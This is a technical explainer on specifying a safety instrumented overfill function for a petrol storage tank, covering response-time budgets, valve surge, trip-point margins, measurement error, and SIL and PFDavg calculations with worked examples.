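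The times in such a budget should be maximums, because a valve that closed in 38 seconds on a mild day may take more than 45 in January. According to Analog Devices, under the standard for safety communication networks, the response time is the sum of the worst cases, and measurements serve only as a plausibility check.

### Whether the second valve belongs in the function's time

The tank's margin should include the 60 seconds for the second valve, but the function's response time should not. If the sheet allowed a response time of 120 seconds, the automatic valve could slow from 45 seconds to 105 and still pass every test, leaving no time for the second valve. The Health and Safety Executive also treats the manual means of stopping a transfer as separate from the automatic function. Including the operator would subject the whole function to the SIL 1 limit for functions that depend on a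 person.

The operator also has less than a minute to respond if the procedure is to wait and see whether the first valve closes, because a failure only becomes apparent after about 56 seconds. If the second valve also needs 45 seconds to close, or 49 including residual flow, about 15 seconds remain for the operator to respond. A better procedure is to close the second valve after every trip without waiting. The operator gets the trip signal after 11 seconds, which leaves a full minute to respond. This doesn't help if the sensor has failed, because there is then no trip signal.

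Even a minute is short by the usual standards for alarms. Akintoye and Harrow cite a 2007 EEMUA guide that recommends allowing an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. They simulated three upsets on a distillation unit, found that each left the operator much less time than that, and concluded that an alarm would not be an effective protection layer. The tank's high-level alarm also fails that standard, because it sounds only nine minutes before overfill. Without credit for the alarm, demands on the trip would be ten times as frequent.

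The Health and Safety Executive claims five minutes from the high-level alarm to no flow in its first two worked examples. That seems defensible for a single practised action from the control room, but the site should have evidence for it. In the third example, a company timed its emergency exercises and adopted a cautious ten minutes for all its tanks. The example tank needed a lower alarm to allow that much time.

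### The half rule

Many engineers require a function to respond within half the process safety time. Chittibabu and Thakore attribute the rule to the US version of IEC 61511 and say it allows for uncertainty about the process safety time. Kenexis reports that some people derive it loosely from the Nyquist theorem, which concerns how often to sample a signal. Kenexis rejects the rule because a function only has to respond in less than the time available.

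For the tank, the rule gives a useful answer only if the time is measured from the trip point. If it were measured from the failure, the time would be 14 minutes, and half of that would allow the seven-minute response that spills 100 m³. A 60-second response needs two minutes from the trip point, which is exactly what the budget provides. If the manual step counted as part of the response, the rule would require four minutes, and the site would lose another 40 m³ of storage.

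Dearden asks what the margin is for, and answers that it allows the equipment to slow down in service. Deposits make valves stick, seals swell and sensors become sluggish. If a component's response time grows by a fraction G each year, after M years it is

T(M) = T(new) × e^(G × M).

The total response time of all the components must still be less than the available time minus any delay from an inaccurate trip setting. Over ten years, the half rule allows the response time to grow by about 7% a year, because e^0.7 is about 2. Dearden finds this disconcertingly high and would question the design of a function that slowed so much. If the response may use 75% of the available time, the permitted growth is 2.9% a year.

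Instead of one rule, Dearden suggests assuming that response time grows by 0.5% a year for logic and electrical equipment, 2% for sensors and valves in clean service, and 7% where deposits or corrosion are likely and the site has no experience of its own. If the tank's sensor and valve slow by 2% a year, the automatic part of the response grows from 60 seconds to about 72 in ten years. If the valve slows by 7% a year instead, the automatic part grows to 108 seconds, which leaves the operator 12 seconds.

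Dearden offers these percentages as suggestions "for want of anything better", not as measurements. The method also barely covers the half rule's original purpose, since a site can be wrong about the available time as well as about its valves. Soponpalarom (2026), in *Process Safety Time (PST)*, slides from Chevron Thailand, compares two estimates of the available time for the same gas separator. A simple calculation gives 5.5 seconds and a dynamic simulation gives 15.3. A six-inch valve with its sensor and controller might need about 6.6 seconds, which is too slow for the first estimate but meets even the half rule on the second.

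Halving an already cautious estimate allows for the same uncertainty twice. For the tank, Dearden's method is better because the time is easy to calculate when the walls are vertical and the pumps have a known maximum flow. A runaway reaction should have a wider margin, though there is no particular reason for it to be half.

The available time can also shrink after it has been calculated. Soponpalarom reports several cases in which safeguards were slower than the process allowed, and warns that changes in operation can make the original design assumptions wrong. For example, if a larger pump filled the tank at 1,500 m³ an hour, the last 40 m³ of space would fill in 96 seconds instead of 120.

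### A refinery steam system with computed times

Temperatures and pressures rarely rise at a constant rate, so engineers often simulate them. Gould, of the engineering contractor Fluor, describes a steam system at a British refinery in the trade magazine PTQ (2025). The system cools steam to 230 °C by spraying it with water from a high-pressure supply and a medium-pressure supply. The existing pipes downstream are designed for 280 °C. A trip closes a valve in the steam line if the steam gets too hot, but recovering from an unnecessary trip could take several shifts.

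If only the high-pressure water fails, the control system can compensate with more medium-pressure water. The designers therefore chose two trip points. At 280 °C a timer starts, and the valve closes only if the steam is still too hot when the timer runs out. At 400 °C the valve closes at once. The simulation assumed that the control system would not compensate, so it showed how long the timer could safely run.

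| Event after the failure | High-pressure water lost | All spray water lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steam reaches 280 °C | 44 s | 6 s |
| Timer runs out, if set to 5 minutes | 5 min 44 s | 5 min 6 s |
| Steam reaches 400 °C | Never (levels off at 393 °C) | 3 min 47 s |
| Pipe wall reaches 280 °C | 6 min 56 s | 5 min 6 s |
| Time left for the function | 1 min 12 s | 1 min 19 s |

A delayed trip alone would not be enough, because with all the spray water gone, its timer runs out just as the pipe reaches its limit (second column). The trip at 400 °C acts early enough to leave 79 seconds.

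The estimated response time is 15 to 60 seconds, including 5 to 40 for the thermowell and 9 to 18 for the valve. PTQ considers the 72 seconds available in the first case enough, subject to a detailed calculation by an instrumentation engineer. However, a 60-second response would leave a margin of only 12 seconds and fail the half rule measured from the trip. Shortening the delay to 4 minutes 12 seconds would satisfy the rule but give the control system 48 seconds less to recover. The process safety time is almost seven minutes if measured from the failure, but that figure greatly overstates the time the function has to respond.

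### When a valve closes too fast

A moving column of petrol has momentum, and a valve that stops it suddenly turns this into pressure. For sudden closure, the pressure rise is

Δp = ρ × a × Δv,

where ρ is the density of the liquid, a the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe and Δv the change in velocity. At 1,200 m³ an hour in a 0.4 m pipe, petrol moves at about 2.65 m/s. With an assumed density of 740 kg/m³ and wave speed of 1,000 m/s, the rise is about 2 million pascals, or 20 bar, on top of the normal pressure.

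Closure counts as sudden if it takes less than 2L/a, the time a pressure wave needs to travel the length of the pipe, L, and back. Until the reflected wave returns, nothing relieves the pressure at the valve. For an assumed 2 km line from a jetty, 2L/a is 4 seconds. For a 25 km pipeline it is 50 seconds, so even the tank's 45-second valve would produce the full 20 bar.

With slower closure, the pressure rise is roughly 2ρLΔv/T, where T is the time the flow takes to stop, which can be much shorter than the valve's closing time. The last column of the table assumes that the flow stops during the final fifth of the valve's movement.

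| Closing time | Rise if the flow falls steadily | Rise if the flow stops in the last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 8 bar | 20 bar |
| 16 s | 5 bar | 20 bar |
| 30 s | 3 bar | 13 bar |
| 45 s | 2 bar | 9 bar |

A valve that moved at the usual inch a second would take 16 seconds, four times the 2L/a limit, and could still cause the full surge. If the line runs at 6 bar and can withstand 19, it has room for 13 bar, so the valve should take at least 30 seconds. A real project would calculate the surge with the valve's own flow curve and the actual pipework, including any flexible hose to a ship. These estimates are good enough to show that the sheet needs a minimum closing time as well as a maximum. The entry could read:

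> The function brings the tank to its safe state within 60 s of the petrol reaching the trip point. The sensor may take up to 10 s and the logic solver up to 1 s, and residual flow may last up to 4 s. The filling valve takes between 30 s and 45 s to close throughout its service life. The trip point leaves a further 60 s for an operator to close the second valve.

### Testing and drift

The 45-second limit applies throughout the valve's life, so a new valve has to close faster. If closing time grows by 2% a year over ten years, the valve should close in about 37 seconds when new, which is also comfortably above the minimum.

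Dearden recommends timing the healthy function when it is first installed and using that result, not the slower design figure, as the baseline for later tests. Suppose the valve closes in 37 seconds when new and in 40 after two years. The growth rate is

ln(40/37) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.039,

or 3.9% a year. The valve passes the test, but at this rate it will reach 45 seconds about five years after installation. A record that says only "valve closed: pass" would hide this. Where a site has no experience of how fast a component slows, Dearden suggests early tests, for example after 3, 6 and 12 months, before moving to the normal interval.

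The test should time the sensor and the valve separately, because a faster valve can mask a slower sensor. If a technician removes a restrictor from the valve's air line during maintenance, the total response time improves, but the faster closure puts the pipe at risk. A valve that closes on a still line has no flow pushing against it, so its closing time may differ from that in a real trip. A test at full flow, however, interrupts a delivery and sends a surge through the pipe. One reasonable compromise is to time the valve at full flow once, at commissioning, and again on a still line the same day, which gives a baseline for later still-line tests.

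## Setting the trip point

Once the response time is specified, an engineer can work out how high the petrol may rise before the function has to act. The trip point must be low enough that the flow stops before the tank overfills, even when it is filling at its fastest and the sensor reads too low.

### The margin rule

For a measurement that rises towards a dangerous value, the rule is

trip point = hazard limit − (greatest rate of rise × response time) − measurement error − other allowances.

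If the danger is a low value, such as too little water in a boiler, the engineer adds the terms to the limit instead. If a reaction speeds up as it heats, the rate changes during the response, so the engineer has to use a simulation to find the largest total rise within the response time.

| Term | Example tank | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard limit | 20.00 m | Physical fact, with some choice about what counts as harm |
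| Greatest rate of rise | 40 mm a minute | Physical fact, for the present pumps and pipes |
| Response time | 2 minutes | Design choice, which tests can check |
| Measurement error | 20 mm | Estimate |
| Surge and thermal expansion | 50 mm | Estimate |

The hazard limit can be below the top of the shell. In the second worked example from the Health and Safety Executive, a tank of the same size has a 0.25 m deep internal roof that floats on the fuel. This roof would strike a stiffening spar 0.25 m below the top of the shell, so the limit is 19.50 m and the trip point is also half a metre lower.

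The rate of rise and the response time have to be the worst combination for the tank in question. Operators may be able to close the valve on the site's fastest-filling tank from the control room, but may have to walk a long way to a hand valve on a slower one. Because its response takes ten minutes, the company in the third worked example needs a margin of 0.4 m instead of 0.08 m at almost the same rate of rise.

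### The tank's trip point

At 40 mm a minute, the level rises 80 mm in two minutes, which gives the Health and Safety Executive's trip point of 19.92 m. The guidance calls this a "bare-minimum figure" because it leaves out level surges during filling and the fuel's expansion afterwards. The figure also makes no allowance for sensor error.

The allowances for these are assumptions here: 20 mm for the sensor, 30 mm for surge and 20 mm for thermal expansion, which is enough for a full tank to warm by about one degree. The trip point becomes

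20.00 − 0.08 − 0.02 − 0.05 = 19.85 m.

At full flow, the petrol takes 3.75 minutes to rise from there to overfill. Half of that is slightly less than the two-minute response time, so a site that applies the half rule from the trip point and counts the second valve in the response has to lower the setting to 19.84 m. The example tank uses this trip point from here on.

In the worst case the calculation covers, the sensor reads 20 mm low and the function trips when the petrol is really at 19.86 m. The first valve fails, the second stops the flow two minutes later at 19.94 m, and surge and expansion bring the level to 19.99 m. The leakage the safe state permits would add about 20 mm over the next 24 hours, but by then the surge has died away and left 30 mm free.

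The estimates total 70 mm, nearly as much as the 80 mm taken up by flow. If the surge were 60 mm instead of 30 mm, the worst-case level would be 20 mm above the top of the shell. A site can check the surge estimate with little effort by recording how much the level reading fluctuates during a few normal deliveries.

The alarm at 19.64 m now sounds five minutes before the trip. Moving the trip, alarm and normal fill levels down by another 10 mm would reduce storage by 5 m³. A lower trip point also leaves less room above the normal operating level, which can cause false trips.

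### The nuclear industry's method

American nuclear plants use a more formal method, which is useful for justifying a figure such as the 20 mm for sensor error. It comes from the International Society of Automation (ISA) standard ANSI/ISA-67.04.01, *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (ISA, 2018). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorses this edition in Regulatory Guide 1.105, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (NRC, 2021).

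The method starts from the analytical limit, the value at which the plant's safety analysis assumes protection will start. This limit already allows for the response time. The limiting setpoint is the analytical limit minus the total loop uncertainty, which is the error that the whole chain of instruments could introduce. Technicians aim for a nominal setpoint, which is usually a little more cautious than the limiting setpoint. The allowable value is the least cautious setting at which they can still count the channel as working when they test it later.

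Babcock & Wilcox's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2012), written for a reactor design under an older edition of the standard, gives a worked example of a high-pressure trip. The table lists its figures, in pounds per square inch (psi), next to those for the example tank.

| Quantity | Reactor pressure | Tank level |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical limit | 1,047.0 psi | 19.87 m |
| Total loop uncertainty | 31.4 psi | 0.02 m |
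| Limiting setpoint | 1,015.6 psi | 19.85 m |
| Further margin | 55.0 psi | 0.01 m |
| Nominal setpoint | 960.6 psi | 19.84 m |
| Allowable value | 975.7 psi | 19.85 m |
| Top of normal operation | 892.0 psi | 19.44 m |

The tank's analytical limit is the 20.00 m limit minus 80 mm for flow and 50 mm for surge and expansion. On the reactor, Babcock & Wilcox base the further margin on engineering judgement, and it is larger than the total calculated uncertainty. So even in this method, the largest part of the gap may come from judgement.

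### Combining the errors

Suppose the tank's sensor has four random errors: up to 8 mm from drift, 7 mm from temperature, 4 mm from its basic accuracy and 4 mm from the equipment used to calibrate it. Suppose also that vapour pressure lifts the roof that carries the sensor, so that it always reads 8 mm low. The total is

√(8² + 7² + 4² + 4²) + 8 ≈ 12 + 8 = 20 mm.

The engineer combines the four random errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, because they are independent and unlikely to all be large in the same direction at once. The variances of independent errors add, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Adding the errors directly would give 23 mm instead of 12 mm. The error from the roof is a bias that always has the same sign, so nothing cancels it and the engineer adds it in full. If a bias could have either sign, Babcock & Wilcox add it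 in the more dangerous direction.

When two errors share a cause, such as a hot day that affects both the sensor and the electronics, the engineer adds them and treats the sum as one random error.

Squaring the errors also increases the largest one's share of the total. On the reactor, environmental effects contribute 27.5 psi and drift 13.75 psi. Halving the drift would reduce the total from 31.4 to about 29 psi, while halving the environmental effects would reduce it to about 20 psi.

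Engineers have disagreed about how to estimate drift over long periods. If a manufacturer specifies 0.25% in six months and the instrument runs for 24 months between calibrations, adding the four periods' drift gives 1%, while taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives 0.5%. The square-root method is right if each period's drift is independent of the last, but an instrument that drifts steadily in one direction needs the full 1%. Babcock & Wilcox use the square-root method. An NRC draft, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (NRC, 2014), required addition, but NRC later dropped it and endorsed the 2018 standard instead. Addition is the safer assumption unless calibration records show that the drift is random.

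### How certain the margin is

The 2018 standard specifies limits on each random error that cover 95% of cases with 95% confidence. The confidence level is needed because engineers estimate errors from a sample. For normally distributed errors, limits of ±1.96 standard deviations cover 95% of cases if the true spread is known, but if it is estimated from ten measurements, the limits must widen to about ±3.4 standard deviations to cover 95% with 95% confidence.

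Half of the errors outside the limits make the function trip early, which does no harm here. As the 2014 draft explains, measurement error therefore takes the process past the analytical limit on at most 2.5% of demands. That is five times a PFDavg of 0.005, and PFDavg doesn't normally include late trips of this kind. On the tank, though, a slightly late trip causes an overfill only if the first valve also fails, the delivery is at full flow, and surge and expansion use up most of their allowance.

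A process without such slack needs a wider limit. For the tank's sensor, reducing the 2.5% to 0.1% would raise the random part from 12 mm to 19 mm and the total error to 27 mm, which still fits within the 160 mm above the trip point. The calculation assumes that the errors still follow a normal distribution that far into the tail, and few sites have enough data to check this.

If the full margin would cause too many false trips, the 2014 draft recommends more accurate instruments or shorter calibration intervals and strongly discourages reducing the margin. The reason, according to ISA's preface, is that too little margin has been the most common cause of settings drifting out of compliance, and some plants had chosen a setpoint exactly equal to the limit.

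### What a test of the setting can reveal

At each test, technicians compare the setting they find with an as-found tolerance, which is the most that it should have changed since the last calibration. It includes drift, basic accuracy and calibration error, but not effects that are absent during the test, such as the heat of an accident. On the tank it is

√(8² + 4² + 4²) ≈ 10 mm,

so a healthy function should trip between 19.83 m and 19.85 m.

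A result of 19.80 m would be safe for the tank but would still require investigation, because a sensor that has drifted 40 mm one way may later drift as far the other way. A check against the allowable value would miss this drift, since that value limits only the dangerous direction. According to NRC, many older plants also derived their allowable values without a consistent analysis, and the as-found tolerance now serves much of their purpose.

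Overestimating the errors is cautious when choosing the trip point but incautious when setting the tolerance for a test, because a wide tolerance can hide a failing instrument. A tolerance that covers 95% of normal changes gives a false warning in about one test in 20, which the 2014 draft treats as a reasonable trade-off.

### A trip point at 99% of tank height

*People Are a Critical Part of Safe Operations*, the February 2023 issue of AIChE's Process Safety Beacon, describes a hazard study at a plant that stored flammable solvents. When the team asked where the high-high level alarm, the last warning before overfill, was set, an engineer said it was at 99% of the tank height. A tank could overflow before an operator had time to respond, so the team stopped the study. Checks on several tanks confirmed the setting, and the plant used a temporary filling procedure until it could install new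 level devices at the right height.

The plant had avoided overfills only because the person who ordered the solvents watched the levels and never ordered more than would fill a tank to 85%. This limit was not written in any procedure, so a new buyer could have caused an overfill with one large order. The alarm had probably never been needed, so the lack of overfills did not show whether it would work.

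AIChE doesn't explain how the plant arrived at 99%, but a round percentage applied to every tank suggests that it was chosen out of habit rather than calculated. The same percentage leaves different amounts of time before overfill on different tanks. On the example tank, 99% is 19.80 m, which leaves five minutes at full flow and would be acceptable for the automatic trip. A tank half as high and half as wide, filling at the same 20 m³ a minute, would go from 99% to overfill in about 38 seconds.

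### A filling rate that rises later

A trip point can also become wrong when the plant changes. If the site fits the larger pump mentioned earlier, which delivers 1,500 m³ an hour, the petrol rises at 50 mm a minute and the two-minute response uses 100 mm. With the other 70 mm, the tank needs 170 mm above the trip point but has only 160 mm. The present setting is adequate up to 1,350 m³ an hour, though the half rule would require a new setting above 1,200 m³ an hour. The larger pump also gives the operator one minute less between the alarm and the trip.

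Routine tests would not reveal the problem, so the site has to record the filling rate with the trip point. Whoever approves a new pump then knows that the trip point depends on the filling rate. The Health and Safety Executive asks sites to document the basis for these margins.

The rate can change during a delivery. ARIA, a French government database of industrial accidents, records that the flow into Buncefield's Tank 912 rose from 550 to 890 m³ an hour when a parallel delivery to another tank stopped. The tank was already overflowing by then, so the increase added to the spill but didn't cause the accident. Where tanks share a pipeline, a tank fills at the greatest rate when no other tank is filling.

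Changing the instruments also requires a new calculation of the trip point. NRC's *Evaluation of Instrument Setpoints During Modifications* (1989) describes how the Oyster Creek nuclear plant replaced some pressure switches with an analogue trip system. The plant chose its margins arbitrarily and did not account for every source of error.

### A measurement that stops following the hazard

The margin rule assumes that the reading keeps rising as the hazard approaches, which did not happen at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005. According to CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), a 170-foot tower had a level transmitter that covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom. At 11:50 on the morning of the accident, the transmitter showed 8.4 feet and falling, while the actual level was 98 feet. Once liquid completely covers this type of instrument, the reading depends on the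 liquid's density, which falls as the liquid warms. The tower overflowed, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people.

One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 that morning, when the level passed 7.6 feet. It stayed on, but operators routinely filled the tower beyond that level during start-up. A second alarm, at 7.9 feet, never sounded. The day-shift operator believed that the level was safe as long as the reading stayed within the transmitter's range. An automatic trip at 7.6 feet could have stopped the filling, because the reading was still following the level at that height. Later readings no longer followed the level, so a trip that relied on them would have failed even with a large margin.

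Chemical Processing's *Instrument Recalibration Solves Vacuum Tower Flooding* describes a similar fault, in which a level instrument showed 40% although the liquid was above its upper connection. A sight glass covering the same range was completely full, which revealed the error.

In a nuclear reactor, the measured variable and the hazard are often different quantities. An anonymous commenter makes this point in NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021). A trip may act on coolant temperature, for example, while the safety limit applies to a quantity the plant can only calculate. NRC replied, correctly, that the safety analysis establishes both limits, but the margin is only as good as the model that connects them, and better sensors would not correct an error in that model.

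The example tank is simpler, because the sensor measures the same level that defines the hazard. Its range still has to extend well above 19.84 m, or the reading could level off before the trip point. The Health and Safety Executive also suggests an alarm for disagreement between the trip sensor and the ordinary tank gauge. After a trip, the operator should check both before a reset, since a falling reading alone may not mean that the level has fallen. The entry could read:

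The function trips when the petrol reaches 19.84 m, and the setting must be between 19.83 m and 19.85 m when tested. The sensor measures levels up to at least 20.00 m with an error of no more than 20 mm. The setting applies to filling rates up to 1,200 m³ an hour. Any change to the pumps, pipeline, valves, sensor or stored liquid requires a new calculation.

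## Setting the target failure probability and integrity level

The tank's sheet now covers what the function must do and how fast. Engineers decide how reliably the function must act by working out the highest failure probability the site can accept and looking up the corresponding safety integrity level. They then check the planned equipment against both.

### The four levels

The scale depends on the function's mode of operation.

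| Level | PFDavg in low-demand mode | Risk reduction (1/PFDavg) | Dangerous failures per hour in high-demand or continuous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The hourly rates range from one dangerous failure in about 11 years (the upper limit for SIL 1) to one in about 114,000 years (the lower limit for SIL 4).

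According to Lundteigen, many railway signalling functions are SIL 4, but some industries exclude SIL 4 as unrealistic. IEC allows several functions with lower levels to share a task, so a SIL 2 and a SIL 1 function can together replace a SIL 3 function, but only if the two fail independently.

### The tank's target by layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis, which the fuel companies used in their studies after Buncefield, can also produce a target. The team works out how often people would die with every safeguard in place except the new function, and compares the result with a tolerable frequency. The new function has to reduce the frequency of deaths to that tolerable level.

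The Health and Safety Executive accepts a safeguard as a protection layer only if it is effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer detects the danger, determines what to do and acts in time, so a high-level alarm without a defined response does not qualify. A layer is auditable if the site can keep checking its performance.

| Step | Factor | Resulting frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
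| Uncontrolled fills | | 0.5 |
| The alarm and operator fail to stop the flow | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| An overfill kills someone | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Tolerable frequency of a fatal overfill | | 0.00001 |

The required failure probability is therefore

PFDavg ≤ 0.00001 / (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.002,

which lies in the SIL 2 band. The function may fail on at most one demand in 500.

The 0.1 chance of a death is an assumption. A team would estimate it from the chances that the weather is calm enough for a large cloud to form, that the cloud ignites, that it explodes, and that someone is close enough to die. For example, a 20% chance of calm weather and a 50% chance of ignition give 0.1 if an explosion is certain and someone is always within 250 m. The Health and Safety Executive tentatively recommends treating an explosion as certain once a cloud ignites in calm, stable weather. It also warns that these factors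 may depend on the overfill itself, since an operator who goes out to investigate a smell of petrol is more likely to be inside the cloud.

The tolerable frequency is also an assumption, set more by policy than by engineering. In the Health and Safety Executive's risk matrix, the risk of an accident that kills one person is broadly acceptable below 0.00001 a year. For two to ten deaths, the limit is 0.000001 a year. Between these limits and 0.0001 a year, the risk is tolerable only if the site has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

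These figures apply to one accident scenario at one tank. A worker who spends a fifth of the year within 250 m of the tank could face a risk of 0.000002 a year from it. The guidance calls for further measures to be considered when the total risk from the whole site reaches half that level. Some early studies after Buncefield applied a limit meant for all hazards to a single event, or divided a limit incorrectly between tanks.

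Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the result depends on each.

| Changed assumption | Required PFDavg | Level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | SIL 2 |
| The alarm and operator fail 19% of the time, as Company A assumed | 0.0011 | SIL 2 |
| A large cloud always ignites | 0.001 | SIL 2 |
| The person who failed to stop the transfer also answers the alarm | 0.0003 | SIL 3 |
| The tolerable frequency is 0.000001 a year | 0.0002 | SIL 3 |
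| The tolerable frequency is 0.0001 a year | 0.02 | SIL 1 |

Changing the tolerable frequency alone can move the function from SIL 1 to SIL 3, so the sheet should record who chose that frequency and why. For comparison, the Health and Safety Executive's benchmark for existing petrol tanks is fully automatic overfill protection at SIL 1.

### Why the sheet needs the number as well as the band

The SIL 2 band covers a factor of ten. A supplier who reads only "SIL 2" could deliver a function with a PFDavg of 0.009, and the frequency of fatal overfills would then be

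0.05 × 0.1 × 0.009 = 0.000045 a year,

or 4.5 times the tolerable figure. The Health and Safety Executive therefore asks for the analysis to pass on a required reliability, such as a PFDavg, to the specification.

IEC accepts either a specific value or the whole band as the target. The band is reasonable if the team used a qualitative method that did not produce a number. Lundteigen reproduces a specification for an offshore gas detector that gives "SIL 2 (PFD < 10⁻²)", a level taken from an industry guideline for that type of function. A site that has calculated a specific value, such as 0.002, has no reason to discard it.

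### PFDavg for one device and for a redundant pair

Suppose dangerous undetected failures, the hidden kind that proof tests look for, occur in a device at a constant rate of λ per hour, and a test every T hours finds and corrects all of them. At t hours after a test, the probability that the device has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when that product is small. The probability rises steadily from zero after one test to λT just before the next, so its average is

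PFDavg ≈ λT/2.

Two valves in series form a redundant pair, because either can stop the flow. If they fail independently, the probability that both have failed is (λt)². Averaged over the test interval, this is

PFDavg ≈ (λT)²/3.

Multiplying the two valves' average failure probabilities would give (λT)²/4, which is too low because both probabilities are highest near the end of the interval. The engineer has to multiply the probabilities at each point in time, then average the product over the interval.

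The valves also have failures in common, such as the same deposits or the same mistake during maintenance. If a fraction β of each valve's failures disables both, the formula becomes

PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

The second term usually dominates. Halving the failure rate cuts the first term to a quarter but the second only to a half.

### The tank's calculation

The example tank's sensor has an assumed rate of 0.0000002 dangerous undetected failures an hour, and each valve has an assumed rate of 0.000001. The logic solver has an assumed PFDavg of 0.0001. With yearly tests, T is 8,760 hours. In the table's two-valve case, an assumed 10% of failures have a common cause.

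| Part | With one valve | With two valves |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.00088 | 0.00088 |
| Logic solver | 0.00010 | 0.00010 |
| Valve or valves | 0.00438 | 0.00046 |
| Total PFDavg | 0.0054 | 0.0014 |

With one valve, the function falls in the SIL 2 band but misses the target failure probability of 0.002, so fatal overfills would occur at 2.7 times the site's tolerable frequency. The function meets the target with two valves.

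The second valve could be the one the operator closes from the control room, if the site connects it to the trip. The operator would then need another way to stop the flow, such as shutting off the supply pump. A second automatic valve also adds a source of false trips.

As with the cooling pumps, a third identical unit would hardly help, since common causes make up about 95% of the pair's failure probability. The 10% common cause share is only an assumption, but the target would still be met with a share as high as about 23%. The sensor is now the largest contributor, and a second sensor would reduce the total to about 0.0006.

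More frequent testing is the alternative to a second valve. With one valve, the function meets the target if technicians test the sensor and valve every four months, which gives a PFDavg of about 0.0019. This avoids buying a valve but triples the number of tests, and any test can leave the function disabled, as the tests of Buncefield's switch did.

The calculations for both designs assume that tests find every failure. If the yearly tests of the sensor and valves instead miss 10% of dangerous failures, and these stay hidden until an overhaul at ten years, the two-valve design's PFDavg over the ten years is about 0.0027, which is above the target. A test that moves the valve but never checks for leakage could easily miss 10% of dangerous failures.

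### How much the calculation method matters

Engineers can also use more elaborate methods. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015) compared four in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*. Fault trees combine individual failures through "and" and "or" gates, Markov models follow a system between states such as working, failed and under repair, and Petri nets simulate many possible histories. The fourth method is a set of approximate equations developed by DNV, Brissaud and Oliveira's employer. These equations extend the formulas above to cover repair times and incomplete tests.

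The comparison covered a single device, a pair in which either device was enough, and a group of three in which two had to work. Each arrangement was tested with low and high failure rates. With the low rates, the methods agreed within about 1%. For the single device, for example, the results ranged from 0.00741 to 0.00746.

At high failure rates, the approximate equations gave results up to 28.5% higher than the Petri nets. These cases did not meet the equations' condition that the failure rate multiplied by the relevant time should be below 0.1. For failures that tests could not find, the product was 0.213. For the tank's valves, the product is about 0.009 even for failures that stay hidden for ten years, so the approximate equations are good enough.

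Brissaud and Oliveira recommend fault trees for most engineering work and Petri nets for systems whose behaviour depends on the order of events. They see little advantage in Markov models, which needed 35 states for three devices. Their comparison gave every method the same failure rates, so it does not measure errors in those rates, and these errors can be much larger than 1%.

### Failure rates from operation

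The Health and Safety Executive warns that manufacturers' data may come from idealised conditions, and that equipment on a real tank may perform considerably worse. A site's own records are more relevant but usually contain too few failures to estimate a failure rate. For example, at the assumed rate, one valve fails dangerously about once in 114 years.

For failure rates based on earlier use, IEC asks for enough experience to support the claim with at least 70% confidence. Even if no valve fails, confirming the tank's assumed rate takes

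−ln(0.3) / 0.000001 ≈ 1.2 million hours,

or 137 valve-years. A depot with ten similar valves would need almost 14 years.

Oil companies therefore pool their records, for example in the OREDA project and in handbooks from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) gives failure rates based on field experience for the components of safety instrumented systems. SINTEF says this edition draws on far more operating experience than the 2013 edition and gives separate rates for several kinds of sensor and final element, according to features such as size, measuring principle and service. These distinctions matter because a large valve in dirty crude oil may stick more often than a small one in clean petrol. But engineers cannot tell from a handbook average whether the valves on a particular tank are worse than most.

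Once the plant is running, the site can compare the design values with its own experience. Lundteigen describes how specialists classify each recorded failure, recalculate the rate of dangerous undetected failures at regular intervals and use it to update PFDavg. If the result is too high, the site has to test more often or replace equipment. If it is well below the target, the site can test less often.

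If the tank's sensor and valves fail twice as often as assumed, the PFDavg with two valves rises to 0.0028, and the site would need to test about every eight months to bring it back to 0.002. More frequent tests do not make the equipment more reliable, so replacing a poor valve may still be better.

Common cause failures are harder to estimate, because two devices rarely fail together at any one site. *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems* notes that few people outside the nuclear industry have studied them systematically in the field. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) used operating experience to derive β values and checklists for specific types of equipment. A checklist is useful because two valves with separate air supplies and different maintenance crews should have a lower β than two that share both.

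### The other conditions of a safety integrity level

A PFDavg between 0.001 and 0.01 does not by itself make a function SIL 2. The equipment also needs enough redundancy, and the people who develop, install and maintain it need suitable methods and skills.

Hardware fault tolerance is the number of dangerous faults that a group of devices can have and still do its job. The tank's two valves can tolerate one fault, and its single sensor can tolerate none. For sensors and valves, the 2003 text from IEC requires a minimum fault tolerance of zero at SIL 1, one at SIL 2 and two at SIL 3. It requires one more if a device tends to fail dangerously without detection. It allows one less if the site chose the device for its record in earlier use, users can adjust only process settings such as the measuring range, and those settings are protected. The tank's single sensor needs this reduction.

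The generic standard, IEC 61508, offers two routes. The first uses the safe failure fraction, which is the share of a device's failures that are either safe or detected:

safe failure fraction = (safe + dangerous detected) / (safe + dangerous detected + dangerous undetected).

The required redundancy also depends on whether engineers fully understand how the device fails. In Lundteigen's example of a SIL 2 function, a programmable pressure sensor with a safe failure fraction of 85% needs a second sensor. One sensor is enough under the second route, which relies on extensive field data instead. These data are hard to obtain, since the certification company exida suggests 30 million operating hours in at least ten applications, which would take a thousand devices 3.4 years to accumulate.

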